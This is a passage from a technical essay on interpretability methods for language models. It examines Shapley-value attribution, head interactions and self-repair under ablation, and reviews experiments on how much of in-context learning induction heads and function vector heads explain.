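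This works if a part that adds nothing to a small set also adds nothing to any larger set that contains the small one. Interdependent heads violate this condition, because A adds nothing alone but adds a full nat once B is present. The minimum is zero for both interdependent and interchangeable heads, so it doesn't distinguish them either. Zheng and Raskutti mention attention heads and circuits as possible players, but they designed the method mainly for variable selection in statistics.

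### Three inputs to an induction head

Redwood's researchers ran into this problem when they tested the textbook account of induction. Testing its three claims separately, they recovered 51% of the loss difference for the queries, 79% for the keys and 90% for the values that the head copies. The three restrictions therefore reduced recovery by 49, 21 and 10 percentage points. Testing all three claims together recovered 35%, whereas it would have recovered 20% if the reductions had added up to 80 points.

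The errors evidently overlap. Once poor queries have directed the head to the wrong position, for example, poor keys may do less further damage. Multiplying the separate scores, 0.51 × 0.79 × 0.90, gives 36%, close to the measured figure. The scores would multiply like this if each restriction removed a fixed fraction of whatever the others had left. The product is also within 1.5 points of the joint score for each of the team's four refined accounts. Five accounts of one small model don't establish a general rule. But if the rule holds here, the effect of restricting the queries depends on the order, lowering the score by 49 points when that restriction is applied first and by about 35 when it is applied last.

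Adding separate errors works well when they are small. For head 10.7, McDougall and colleagues retained 81.1% of the effect when they restricted only what the head writes and 95.2% when they restricted only what it reads. Adding the two errors predicts 76.3% for both restrictions together, and multiplying the scores predicts 77.2%. Both predictions are close to the measured 76.9%, so the argument that interacting parts have no separate shares has little force here.

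To divide an induction head's work among its three inputs by Shapley value, a researcher would also have to test the claims two at a time, for eight combinations in all. Saurez, Sengar and Har (2026), in *Circuit Fingerprints*, made this kind of division for heads in the name-completion task. They took each input either from the original prompt or from the contrast prompt, and scored how closely the head's output pointed towards the right answer. Writing s for that score, the query's value is:

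Shapley value of Q = ⅓ × [s(Q) − s(none)] + ⅙ × [s(QK) − s(K)] + ⅙ × [s(QV) − s(V)] + ⅓ × [s(QKV) − s(KV)]

The name movers' scores came mostly from their queries. This fits Wang and colleagues' circuit, where earlier heads alter those queries. However, the scores are shares of alignment with an answer, not of loss.

### Self-repair

Interactions are harder to handle when later components change what they do in response to an ablation. Wang and colleagues saw this when they removed the name movers and the logit difference fell by only 5%. To measure such compensation, researchers compare the change in the final logit with the change in the component's direct effect, meaning what the component itself adds to that logit:

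self-repair = change in logit − change in direct effect

If a head adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5), or 0.3.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, tested whether a model with 7 billion parameters compensates when a layer is ablated. They used 1,209 prompts about facts, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. They ablated one whole layer at a time by replacing its output with its output on other prompts. In their examples, ablating an attention layer made a later attention layer contribute more to the favoured token. Late MLP blocks, which normally lower that token's logit, lowered it less. When a middle layer was ablated, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit, so the ablation would show only about 30% of the layer's direct contribution.

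Wang and colleagues suspected that backup heads come from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network. McGrath and colleagues' model was trained without dropout, so there must be another cause. They also ask whether credit for the output should go to the layer that produces the effect in the intact model or to the components that would produce it if that layer were missing.

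Using factual prompts and ablating whole layers could have exaggerated self-repair, so Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated single heads on text from The Pile, the collection used to train the Pythia models. They tested models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama families, focusing on the 2% of tokens where each head had its largest direct effect. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but it was incomplete on average and varied widely from token to token. On some tokens it exceeded the head's original contribution, so the model did better without the head. Because of this variation, no single correction factor would turn an ablation result into the head's direct effect.

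Some of the repair requires no backup component. Removing a head usually shrinks the residual stream, so the rescaling step before the logits, called LayerNorm, amplifies what the other components contribute. If LayerNorm divides the stream by S before the ablation and by S′ after it, and no later component responds, then:

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

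Suppose the original logit is 15, the head contributes 0.5 of it, and S/S′ is 1.02. The first term adds 0.30 and the second subtracts 0.51. The logit therefore falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5, because the 2% change in scale offsets more than half of the head's contribution.

Rushing and Nanda estimate that LayerNorm makes up for about 30% of a head's direct effect on average across many layers. They capped the figure for each token between 0% and 100% to keep extreme values from dominating, and they describe the result as a rough indication. They also present the 30% as a share of self-repair, which has a different denominator. If self-repair restored 60% of a head's direct effect and LayerNorm restored 30%, LayerNorm would account for half of the repair.

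Another source of repair is a later component that partly cancels an earlier one. If a head adds 1 to a logit and a neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, removing the head also removes the subtraction, and the logit falls by only 0.3. Rushing and Nanda found a head in Llama 7B for which one neuron in the last MLP block could make up for 10% of the head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases studied. Copy suppression produces the same result through attention. When McDougall and colleagues ablated the three main name movers in GPT-2 Small, heads 10.7 and 11.10 had less of a prediction to suppress. This accounted for 39% of the self-repair they measured, a figure that applies only to the name task. Backup heads, which work differently, supplied much of the rest.

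Self-repair affects a list of important heads less than it affects their exact percentages. Rushing and Nanda point out that a few heads matter far more than the rest, so even a large underestimate will usually leave them at the top. Heads near the cut-off are most likely to be wrongly included or left out.

### Causes that single ablations miss

Philosophers studied the same difficulty long before ablation was used on neural networks. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, traces the logic of ablation to David Lewis's counterfactual theory of causation. In its simplest version, one event causes another if the second would not have happened without the first. In a well-known problem case, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and either rock alone would have broken it. The bottle would still have broken if only one of them had thrown, so the test identifies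 neither throw as a cause. Philosophers call such an event overdetermined.

In a neural network, either of two neurons might be enough to drive a third close to its maximum. Removing one then barely changes the third, so a search that removes neurons one at a time misses both. The two neurons may still have different functions overall. Mueller imagines one that detects geographical terms and another that detects political terms, both of which help the model predict the names of countries. They could look interchangeable on a narrow set of prompts, but their effects would differ on more varied ones.

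Backup heads are a different case, known as preemption, as when Suzy's rock breaks a bottle that Billy's would have broken a moment later. Mueller expects ablation to find the active head but to miss its backup until the experimenter has removed the active one. Ablation finds the active head only if the backup compensates incompletely, because a perfect backup would make the active head look useless too.

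Mueller recommends adding activity as well as removing it. A component can cause a behaviour if switching it on produces that behaviour in a prompt where the component is normally inactive, even if ablating it has no effect. This test would find either of the two interchangeable heads, but it would miss interdependent heads if they were tested one at a time, because neither can produce the behaviour alone, so a search needs both activation and ablation tests.

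Mueller acknowledged in 2024 that nobody had yet demonstrated true overdetermination in a large language model, and that parallel causes in neural networks usually add up, at least in part. Removing any one of them then has a measurable effect. Mueller still thinks the risk matters, because models may store some kinds of information more redundantly than others, and single ablations would systematically miss those kinds.

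### Measuring the interaction itself

Instead of dividing an interaction between the parts, a researcher can report it separately. For two heads it is:

interaction of A and B = v(both) − v(A) − v(B) + v(neither)

The result is −1 nat for the interchangeable heads, +1 for the interdependent heads and 0 for the independent ones. The Shapley value doesn't distinguish interchangeable heads from interdependent ones because it gives each head its solo contribution plus half of the interaction. That comes to ½ nat for both an interchangeable head (1 − ½) and an interdependent one (0 + ½).

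MacLeod, Nitishinskaya and Shlegeris extend the idea to any number of parts. They write a model's output as its average over a chosen distribution of inputs, plus a contribution from each part, plus an interaction for each pair, each group of three, and so on. Suppose a model outputs x × y, and x and y vary independently with averages of 2 and 3. When x is 4 and y is 5, the output of 20 is the sum of an average of 6, a contribution of 6 from x, a contribution of 4 from y and an interaction of 4. A researcher who reports only the separate contributions leaves the interaction unexplained.

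MacLeod and colleagues also suggest a check that takes less compute. It compares the effect of ablating a group of heads together with the sum of the effects of ablating each head alone. A mismatch proves that the heads interact, but a match is weaker evidence that they don't, because positive and negative interactions can cancel.

*The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues, 2026) argues that even a score for each pair can mislead. It uses a function of three binary inputs that outputs 1 when an odd number of the inputs are 1. If any one input is unknown, the other two give no information about the output. Some established pair scores are zero for this function, and others spread the three-way effect over the pairs as if the pairs produced it.

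Their alternative gives each part three scores. They measure how much adding the part improves performance in every possible context, meaning every set of other players that could be running. From these gains they calculate:

unique = smallest gain in any context

redundant = gain when added alone − smallest gain

synergistic = largest gain in any context − gain when added alone

An interchangeable head has scores of 0, 1 and 0 nats, an interdependent head has 0, 0 and 1, and an independent head has ½, 0 and 0. The method distinguishes cases that the Shapley value treats alike, but its scores are no longer shares of a total. Each head's scores sum to its largest gain, which is 1 nat for each of the two interchangeable heads, although together they save only 1 nat.

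Aghilar and colleagues applied the method to ten heads from the name circuit in GPT-2 Small. They ran all 1,024 combinations, mean-ablating the heads left out, and measured the logit difference. Four of the ten show how much the results vary:

| Head | Gain when added alone | Unique | Redundant | Synergistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0, detects repeated names | 0.320 | 0.156 | 0.164 | 0.796 |
| 8.6, steers the name movers | 0.467 | 0.320 | 0.147 | 1.348 |
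| 9.6, name mover | 0.153 | −1.214 | 1.368 | 0.038 |
| 10.0, name mover | −0.235 | −0.245 | 0.010 | 1.018 |

Head 10.0 lowers the logit difference when it is the only one of the ten running, but raises it by 0.783 in its best context. A likely reason is that a name mover without the heads that steer it is as likely to copy the wrong name as the right one. Aghilar and colleagues describe such heads as nearly invisible to ordinary ablation, but the solo scores alone don't support that description. A solo score comes from keeping one head and ablating the other nine, while an ordinary ablation removes one head from the full model.

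The results for pairs agree better with what researchers already knew. The duplicate-token head and the induction head supply the same information by different routes, and Aghilar and colleagues found redundancy of 0.226 and no synergy between them. Induction heads work in sequence with the heads that steer the name movers, and those pairs averaged 0.383 for synergy and 0.003 for redundancy. The first pair comes close to the overdetermination that Mueller described, but each head still has a positive unique score. Removing either one always has some effect, as Mueller expected of most parallel causes.

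### The cost of testing every combination

With n parts there are 2^n combinations. Ten heads require 1,024 runs over the prompts. Aghilar and colleagues did this for five samples of prompts in about 21 minutes on an ordinary processor. The full name circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million combinations. All 144 heads of GPT-2 Small have about 2 × 10^43, too many for any computer to run.

Sampling makes the Shapley value feasible to estimate. A researcher adds the parts one at a time in a random order, records each one's contribution, and averages the contributions over many such orders. The standard error shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of orders. If a head's contribution varies between orders with a standard deviation of 0.1 nats, 1,000 orders give a standard error of about 0.003 nats. For 144 heads that takes about 144,000 runs, which is still a lot of computation.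 An error of 0.003 nats would also be too large for measuring a head that lowers the loss by only 0.001 nats.

The smallest and largest gains are harder to estimate from a sample than the average gain, because the sample may miss the combinations that produce them. If it does, the estimate of the smallest gain, which is the unique score, can only be too high, and the estimate of the largest gain can only be too low. Aghilar and colleagues reduce another source of error by using the same substitute data in all four runs needed to measure an interaction, so much of the noise cancels. In the name task, this cut the variance by a median factor of 886.

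Ignoring larger groups is another way to save time. Bouchaffra (2026), in *A Game-Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher-Order Synergy in Attention Heads*, approximates Shapley values from single heads and pairs. For the 12 heads in a GPT-2 layer, this takes 78 terms instead of one for each of the 4,096 subsets. The approximation is exact only if no group of three or more heads interacts. Bouchaffra also measures how varied the positions heads attend to are, not how much the heads reduce the loss, and gives the pair term the opposite sign from the one in the paper's general formula. Removing the lowest-scoring 20% of heads still raised GPT-2's loss less than removing random heads did (about 0.16 nats against 0.29 on school mathematics problems). When 12% or fewer of the heads were removed, choosing them at random was sometimes better.

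Gradients estimate the effect of a very small change to a part and take even less compute. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) uses them to trace how small pieces of a model's weights affect one another on a given prompt, and acknowledges that this reduces a non-linear interaction to a single number. If two interchangeable heads are both active, a small change to either may have no effect, so a gradient can miss them, just as ablating only one of them does.

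### Who counts as a player

Shapley values depend on how a researcher divides the model into players, and more computation cannot settle which division to use. A different division can change a head's share even though the model stays the same. Suppose heads A and B are interchangeable, so each has a share of one half. The researcher then splits A into two players, A1 and A2. If B, A1 and A2 are each sufficient alone, each gets one third, and A's total rises to two thirds. If A works only when both of its halves are running, A1 and A2 get one sixth each, and A's total falls to one third.

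A's share changes with how the parts are divided only because the parts interact. If A and B were independent and the effects of A's halves added up, A would keep its share of one half under any division. So the Shapley value depends on an arbitrary choice when parts interact, which is when researchers most need it because single ablations also fail.

The choice of players can change the results substantially. When Aghilar and colleagues expanded their analysis from ten heads to 26, the solo gain of head 8.6 fell from 0.467 to 0.017, because it was now measured without 25 other heads instead of nine. The head's synergy score rose from 1.348 to 2.568. In the smaller analysis, pairs of heads that steer the name movers were mainly synergistic, with averages of 0.200 for synergy and 0.039 for redundancy. In the larger analysis, which included the same pairs, the averages were 0.148 for synergy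 and 0.158 for redundancy.

Even the sign of a head's contribution can depend on which other heads are running. Head 10.7, one of the 16 heads added, raised the logit difference by 1.05 when none of the other 25 heads was running, and lowered it by 2.02 in its least favourable context. Copy suppression explains at least the second figure, because the head can do most harm when other heads strongly predict the right name. One cannot usefully say what percentage of the name task head 10.7 explains without specifying which other heads are running.

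Defenders of Shapley values can reply that every measurement requires a choice of units, which often follows from the purpose. For example, an engineer who wants to delete whole heads should use heads as players. This reply is fair for engineering, but it is less convincing for a claim about how much of a model a mechanism explains, because heads are part of the model's design, and the mechanism may occupy part of one head or be spread over several.

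The sceptical argument is weaker against groups than against single parts. Two interchangeable heads have no clear separate shares, but removing both raises the loss by 1 nat, and a researcher who treats them as one mechanism can report that figure without dividing it. The group may still interact with the rest of the model. To check, the researcher can treat the mechanism as head A in the first table and a chosen set of other components as head B, and make the same four runs. If adding the mechanism to a model without those components lowers the loss by 0.3 nats, but removing it from the full model raises the loss by only 0.1, then 0.2 nats of the mechanism's effect overlaps with the effect of those components.

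## How much of in-context learning induction heads account for

In-context learning is a model's ability to use the text in its context without any change to its weights. Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it, might be the mechanism behind most in-context learning in large models. Researchers who later removed induction heads from larger models got results that seem to contradict each other. In some experiments the models could barely learn from examples any more, while in others they lost no more of this ability than they would have lost with random heads removed.

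Much of the disagreement arises because researchers use "in-context learning" to mean two things. Many mean few-shot learning, which they test by giving the model several solved examples of a task and an unsolved one, such as "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:", and counting how often it completes the last one correctly. Others mean that a model predicts later tokens in ordinary text better than earlier ones because it has more context. People who want to weigh mechanisms by loss across all text tend to favour this second meaning, and people who start from a behaviour tend to favour few-shot accuracy.

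Olsson and colleagues chose the loss version so that their result would not depend on which tasks they picked, and accepted that it would not isolate any particular skill. Their measure, with the sign arranged so that higher is better, is:

token-loss difference = loss at the 50th token − loss at the 500th token

The measure mostly excludes gains from identifying the language and type of document, because a model has usually identified both by the 50th token. A token-loss difference of 0.4 nats means the model gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50.

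### A jump early in training

Olsson and colleagues studied 34 models with one to 40 layers, the largest with 13 billion parameters, and saved snapshots of each during training. The token-loss difference began below 0.15 nats. In every model with more than one layer, it rose to about 0.4 nats between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training and stayed there. Induction heads formed in the same period. One-layer models, which cannot form induction heads, never gained much from context.

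If induction heads caused the whole jump, they would account for at least 0.25 of the 0.4 nats, or 63%, but the timing does not prove that they did. Large models have many heads that use the output of earlier heads, and the team acknowledges that other such combinations might form in the same period and together contribute more than induction heads do.

The jump does not depend on the choice of positions 50 and 500. Before it, the loss largely stopped improving after about the 50th token, whereas afterwards it kept improving later in the context. To summarise how the models' predictions changed during training, the team recorded each snapshot's losses on the same 10,000 tokens. They treated each list of losses, called a per-token loss vector, as a point in a space with 10,000 dimensions, and used principal component analysis to find the directions in which the points differ most. Plotted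 along the top two directions, each model's snapshots trace a path through training, and the paths of all but the one-layer models turn sharply while the induction heads are forming. The change therefore affects the model's predictions broadly. However, two directions leave out most of the detail, and a turn in the path does not identify its cause.

Predictions of individual tokens are more suggestive. On the opening of the first Harry Potter book, the models became much better at completing "The Dursleys", a repeated phrase. They became worse at "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier instances of "Mrs". Copying would produce both changes, but this is only one passage.

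The team also intervened in training. An induction head needs keys that carry information about the preceding token, which normally requires help from an earlier layer. They changed the design so that each head could mix its keys directly:

new key at position j = s × key at j + (1 − s) × key at j − 1

The model learns s, a number between 0 and 1, separately for each head. With these "smeared" keys, one-layer models did acquire the large gain from context, and two-layer models acquired it earlier than usual. This is better evidence than the timing because the team changed only the keys and the gain changed as a result. It shows that matching on the preceding token is enough to produce the gain in small models, but it is little evidence of what else a 40-layer model might be doing.

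### Why removing other heads raised the score

The strongest evidence comes from more than 50,000 ablations in which Olsson and colleagues zeroed a single head's output but kept later heads' attention patterns unchanged. Like Elhage and colleagues' term importance analysis, this method therefore attributes induction entirely to the induction head. In small models without MLP blocks, almost all of the token-loss difference appeared to come from induction heads.

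Removing most other heads made the token-loss difference go up. Their explanation is that a model can often predict a token in two ways, from general knowledge of the language or by copying from the context. If a researcher removes a head that supplies general knowledge, copying makes up for some of the damage, and it can do so more often late in a text, where there is more to copy. Invented numbers show the effect:

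| Run | Loss at token 50 | Loss at token 500 | Token-loss difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 3.0 nats | 2.6 nats | 0.4 nats |
| Grammar head removed | 3.3 nats | 2.8 nats | 0.5 nats |

The model is now worse at both positions, but its score has risen by a quarter. A head can therefore lower the loss at every position and still have a negative share of the token-loss difference. So "almost all of the token-loss difference" does not mean almost all of the reduction in loss that a model gets from context, and it is not a share of the model's total loss.

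The team had no ablations for their large models. Testing every head separately becomes expensive quickly, because a larger model has more heads and each run costs more. By their estimate, a model ten times the size needs about 21 times the computation. They graded their evidence accordingly:

| Claim about induction heads | Small models without MLP blocks | Small models with MLP blocks | Large models |
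|---|---|---|---|
| They contribute to in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, from correlations and known mechanics |
| They account for most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, from correlations only |

Later writers have often cited the paper without mentioning these grades. The claim that induction heads account for most in-context learning in large models has the weakest support.

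Readers should also have been cautious about the measure because, after the jump, a two-layer model and the 13-billion-parameter model had roughly the same token-loss difference. Larger models predict better at every position, but they gain most of their advantage within the first ten tokens and keep it after that. Large models are much better than two-layer ones at learning tasks from examples, so the token-loss difference evidently doesn't capture something that matters for few-shot learning.

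### Removing induction heads from models with 8 and 20 billion parameters

Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, directly measured the few-shot accuracy of Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B. To find induction heads, they gave each model a repeated sequence of random tokens and measured how strongly each head attended to the token that came after the current token's earlier occurrence. They then mean-ablated the top 1% or 3% of heads, which is about 10 or 31 heads in Llama-3-8B. As a control, they ablated the same number of random heads from the same layers.

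In one task, the model had to label four letters "Foo" if they alternated, as in X H X H, and "Bar" if they were random. Guessing gives 50%. With ten examples in the prompt, the results were:

| Heads ablated | Llama-3-8B | InternLM2-20B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.3% | 88.1% |
| Top 1% of induction heads | 59.7% | 73.4% |
| Random 1% | 85.9% | 86.9% |
| Top 3% of induction heads | 51.5% | 72.5% |
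| Random 3% | 79.7% | 84.1% |

Llama-3-8B scored 41.3 points above guessing, and removing only about ten induction heads eliminated 31.6 of those points, or 77%. The same calculation gives 39% for InternLM2-20B.

Induction heads also helped when the model could not rely on matching identical words. In another task, pairs such as a fruit and an animal had one label, and pairs such as a piece of furniture and a profession had the other. Crosbie and Shutova excluded any example from the prompt that was of the same type as the test pair and shared a word with it. Llama-3-8B still labelled 99.4% of pairs correctly with ten examples. Ablating the 3% of heads with the highest induction scores reduced this to 69.4%, while ablating a random 3% left it at 98.3%.

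For ordinary language tasks they defined a quantity that comes closer to a share of few-shot learning:

benefit from examples = accuracy with ten examples − accuracy with none

Removing the top 1% of induction heads from Llama-3-8B cut the benefit it got from in-context examples by 63.8% when the task was to tell subjective sentences from objective ones, compared with 11.8% for random heads. On a sentiment task, it cut the benefit by 113%, so the model did worse with examples than it had done without them. On a hate-speech task, however, removing induction heads reduced the benefit no more than removing random heads did.

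To find out whether the heads helped through induction or in some other way, they left the heads in place and blocked only their attention to tokens that had followed earlier tokens similar to the current one. On the alternating-letters task, blocking this pattern in the top 1% of Llama-3-8B's heads reduced accuracy to 65.3%, nearly as low as when the heads were removed. In InternLM2-20B, blocking it in the top 3% reduced accuracy to 61.2%, lower than when the heads were removed. This may be because a head's attention weights must sum to one, so a blocked head attends to other tokens instead and may pass on misleading information.

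This test is more specific than ablating whole heads, but it still doesn't isolate copying. In the letter tasks, Crosbie and Shutova blocked attention to labels, line breaks and colons. The same block would also disrupt a head that uses the labels to identify the task.

They also point out that their experiments could not show whether induction heads are the only mechanism involved. Removing one part shows how much worse the model does without it, but not how many other parts would have a similar effect if removed.

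### Function vector heads

Another group of heads does matter. A function vector head carries a compact representation of the task that the examples in a prompt demonstrate. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared these heads with induction heads in 12 models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama 2 families, with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They identified function vector heads in three steps:

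1. Run the model on many prompts for one task, and average each head's output.
2. Shuffle the answers in the examples, so that the prompt no longer shows what the task is.
3. Put one head's average output from step 1 into a run on a shuffled prompt, and see how much more probable the right answer becomes.

function vector score = probability of right answer with the average output put in − probability without it

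A head scores highly if its output is enough to make the rest of the model perform the task. Yin and Steinhardt averaged the scores over many tasks. The summed outputs of the top 2% of heads restored most of the accuracy lost on shuffled prompts in nearly every model.

The top 2% of heads by function vector score and the top 2% by induction score are mostly different. The two sets share no heads in seven of the 12 models, and in the other five, 5% to 15% of the induction heads are also function vector heads. But the scores are related. A typical function vector head has a higher induction score than 90% to 95% of the heads in its model, and a typical induction head has a similarly high function vector score.

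Because of this correlation, heads chosen by induction score alone will include some that also carry function vectors, so the effect of removing them can be misleading. When Yin and Steinhardt removed heads this way, they too found that few-shot accuracy fell more than when they removed random heads. They then repeated the experiment, sparing the top 2% of function vector heads when they removed induction heads, and the top 2% of induction heads when they removed function vector heads. They tested removing between 1% and 20% of heads, on 19 tasks with ten examples in each prompt.

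In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads while keeping function vector heads lowered few-shot accuracy about as little as removing random heads. Removing function vector heads still lowered it a lot, and the difference between the two effects was greater in larger models. In the smallest model, with 70 million parameters, removing either group had about the same effect.

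By contrast, in models with at least 345 million parameters, removing induction heads reduced the token-loss difference more than removing function vector heads did. Yin and Steinhardt conclude that the two measures capture different things, and that this explains most of the conflict between their results and earlier work.

Sparing the shared heads means that whatever they do isn't counted towards induction. If some of them help by copying, the experiment understates what induction contributes. The same exclusion applied to function vector heads, which still mattered. This supports Yin and Steinhardt's ranking of the two groups, but it doesn't show that induction contributes almost nothing.

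Crosbie and Shutova's models were larger than any of these, so model size cannot explain the conflict. Crosbie and Shutova did not spare function vector heads, and they also used tasks in which the prompt almost always contained the right answer, such as "Foo" or "Yes", as the label of an earlier example. A head that copies the label of the most similar example can solve such a task, but it cannot produce "Cairo" if "Cairo" is not in the prompt. Both results could therefore be correct if induction heads are essential for choosing among labels in the prompt but much less important for producing answers that are not there.

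### The effect at each position

In October 2026, Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026), in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, repeated the comparison and measured the loss at every position up to 4,096. They trained three models on the same 100 billion tokens:

- an ordinary model with 36 layers and 3 billion parameters
- a depth-grown model, which starts with four layers and reaches 36 because the training procedure repeatedly duplicates four layers from the middle
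- a looped model, which runs eight of its 28 layers twice and so also applies 36 layers to each token

In all three models, removing function vector heads hurt few-shot performance more than removing induction heads did, while removing induction heads reduced the token-loss difference more. This confirms that the split Yin and Steinhardt found also holds in newer and differently built models.

The loss at each position in the text shows where the split comes from. Kapl and colleagues removed about 51 of the 576 heads (9%), again sparing the top heads of the other group. Removing function vector heads raised the loss soon after the start of a text, and the increase stayed roughly the same from there on. Removing induction heads raised the loss by less at first, but the increase kept growing as the text went on.

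The token-loss difference is the loss at an early position minus the loss at a later one, so raising both losses equally leaves it unchanged. Suppose removing function vector heads raises the loss by 0.30 nats at position 50 and 0.32 at position 500, while removing induction heads raises it by 0.05 and 0.20. The token-loss difference then falls by only 0.02 nats without function vector heads and by 0.15 without induction heads, even though removing function vector heads raises the loss more at both positions.

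In the ordinary model, function vector heads mattered more to the loss than induction heads did, even late in the text. Ranking mechanisms by how much loss they save across all text therefore puts function vector heads higher in this model, which agrees with the few-shot results. Induction heads rank higher specifically on the token-loss difference, which is a poor stand-in for average loss.

In the grown and looped models, by contrast, induction heads overtook function vector heads at later positions, and removing them reduced few-shot performance more than in the ordinary model. A possible reason is that ten of the grown model's 12 strongest induction heads descend from two heads in the original four-layer model, which were already doing induction before the first duplication. How much a model relies on induction therefore depends partly on how its developers built it, even with the same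 training text and the same number of layers applied. Kapl and colleagues trained each model only once, so some of the difference may be chance.

They also found that the token-loss difference declined over training in all three models, even as few-shot performance improved, because predictions of early tokens improved faster than predictions of later ones. Olsson and colleagues had found that the measure stayed flat after its early jump. In either case, it does not reflect improvement in learning from examples.

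### Training a model without rewarding it for copying

Ablation does not show whether a model needs induction heads to learn these skills. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, tested this with a training method called HAPAX, after the linguists' term for a word that occurs only once in a text. The method leaves a token out of the loss whenever the pair formed by that token and the one before it has already occurred in the passage. If "the Dursleys" appears twice, the model still reads the second "Dursleys" but is not trained to predict it.

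They trained the HAPAX model, which has a billion parameters, on 41.7 billion tokens in this way, along with an ordinary model for comparison. The rule removed 31.7% of tokens from the loss. In the ordinary model, 12 of 128 heads put more than 80% of their attention on the right place in repeated random tokens. In the HAPAX model only one did, and six of its ten best-matching heads lowered the probability of the token that an induction head would copy. The HAPAX model's accuracy at continuing a repeated random sequence was 66% lower than the ordinary model's.

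Training on fewer tokens did not cause the HAPAX model's low accuracy at repeating random sequences. After 5,000 training steps, its accuracy was 13.3%, compared with 93.7% for the ordinary model and 93.5% for a control model that left out the same number of tokens, chosen at random.

The team then tested abstractive tasks, in which the model has to supply the answer itself, such as naming a country's capital or translating a word. With five examples in each prompt, average accuracy over 34 tasks was 19.5% for the HAPAX model and 20.6% for the ordinary one. The HAPAX model did better on 13 of the 22 tasks where the difference was statistically significant. But it did much worse on three of these 34 tasks, all involving whole sentences, where its accuracy was 9.4%, compared with 39.2% for the ordinary model.

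Some of these tasks have few possible answers, so the right one can still appear in the prompt by chance. When the team excluded examples that shared the right answer, the ordinary model's average fell to 15.1% and the HAPAX model's rose to 22.1%. The HAPAX model was now ahead on 26 of the 28 tasks with significant differences. The ordinary model's accuracy on the three sentence tasks fell from 39.2% to 4.7%, so most of its apparent skill on them had come from reusing labels in the prompt.

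The HAPAX model's lead in this second test may not reflect better learning from examples. The masking rule removes the reward for copying, but it also teaches the model not to copy. If the current token has appeared before, the next token counts towards the loss only when it differs from every token that followed the current token earlier. After a repeated token, the model therefore trains only on cases where copying would be wrong. In a prompt of solved examples, every answer follows the same punctuation mark, so a model trained this way will avoid the earlier answers. That helps in this test, because none of the earlier answers is correct.

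The more modest conclusion still holds despite this objection, because a model cannot name the capital of Egypt merely by avoiding Athens and Beijing. The HAPAX model learned to perform such tasks from examples at about the same point in training as the ordinary model, without the sudden formation of many strong induction heads. Two further runs with other random seeds and a comparison at 2.8 billion parameters showed similar trends. But accuracy was low throughout, at only 6.1% for word translation, so the experiment provides little evidence about more demanding kinds of in-context learning.

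Şahin and colleagues also compared the token-loss difference of the HAPAX model and the ordinary model. Over all positions, the ordinary model showed the familiar jump, while the HAPAX model's score got worse during training. When they kept only texts in which copying could predict neither the 50th nor the 500th token, the ordinary model showed no jump, and the two models' scores were statistically indistinguishable. The jump that Olsson and colleagues discovered thus seems to consist mostly of learning to copy.

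### A third of the tokens is not a third of the loss

The 31.7% is the share of tokens that exact copying could predict. It is not the share of language modelling that induction explains, because many of those tokens can be predicted without copying. For example, if "of the" has occurred earlier in a passage, the rule covers the next "the" after "of", which any model would predict from word statistics alone.

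Copyable tokens also tend to be easy, so their share of the loss is smaller than their share of the tokens. Suppose that, with induction heads intact, the 31.7% of tokens that are copyable have an average loss of 0.8 nats and the rest average 3.5. The overall average is then 2.64 nats, and copyable tokens contribute 0.25 of it, or about 10%. If their average loss would have been 1.4 nats without induction heads, the heads reduce the overall average by 0.6 × 0.317, or 0.19 nats per token.

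The losses that Şahin and colleagues measured cannot replace these invented figures. After 5,000 steps, loss on held-out text was 2.67 nats for the ordinary model, 2.70 for the randomly masked one and 3.76 for the HAPAX model. The gap between the last two is 1.06 nats, which would be 3.3 nats per copyable token if it all fell on those tokens. This gap probably overestimates what induction saves, because the HAPAX model has learned to predict that repeated phrases will not continue as before, so it does worse on them than a model without induction heads would.

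### Needed for learning, or used afterwards

A model that has induction heads may come to rely heavily on them for a task that it would have learned to do another way without them. HAPAX therefore doesn't contradict Crosbie and Shutova, who studied normally trained models. Ablating heads in a finished model also doesn't show that the model couldn't have learned the task without them.

Ablating heads at the end of training could also miss a role that induction played earlier. Yin and Steinhardt followed heads through the training of seven Pythia models. Induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function vector heads at around step 16,000. Many heads that ended up carrying function vectors had high induction scores early on, which then declined. No head shifted from function vectors to induction. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that induction may be a stepping stone to a better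 mechanism that partly replaces it.

HAPAX weakens this idea without disproving it. Function vector heads still formed in the HAPAX model and still mattered for abstractive tasks, so they do not depend on a large group of strong induction heads forming first. But the model still did some copying, and a few weak induction heads might be enough to help function vector heads form.

Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, approached training from the opposite side by giving models extra practice at copying. Early in training they mixed in short sequences of 20 random tokens followed by the same 20 again. They compared the results with models that had trained only on natural text, at three sizes from 130 million to a billion parameters. They then removed the strongest induction heads in each layer and measured the change in few-shot score on a set of simple tasks:

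| Model size | Natural text only | With copying practice | Natural text only, random heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 130 million | −22.6% | −4.9% | +17.0% |
| 500 million | −14.6% | −10.3% | −4.2% |
| 1 billion | −19.5% | −14.5% | −4.0% |

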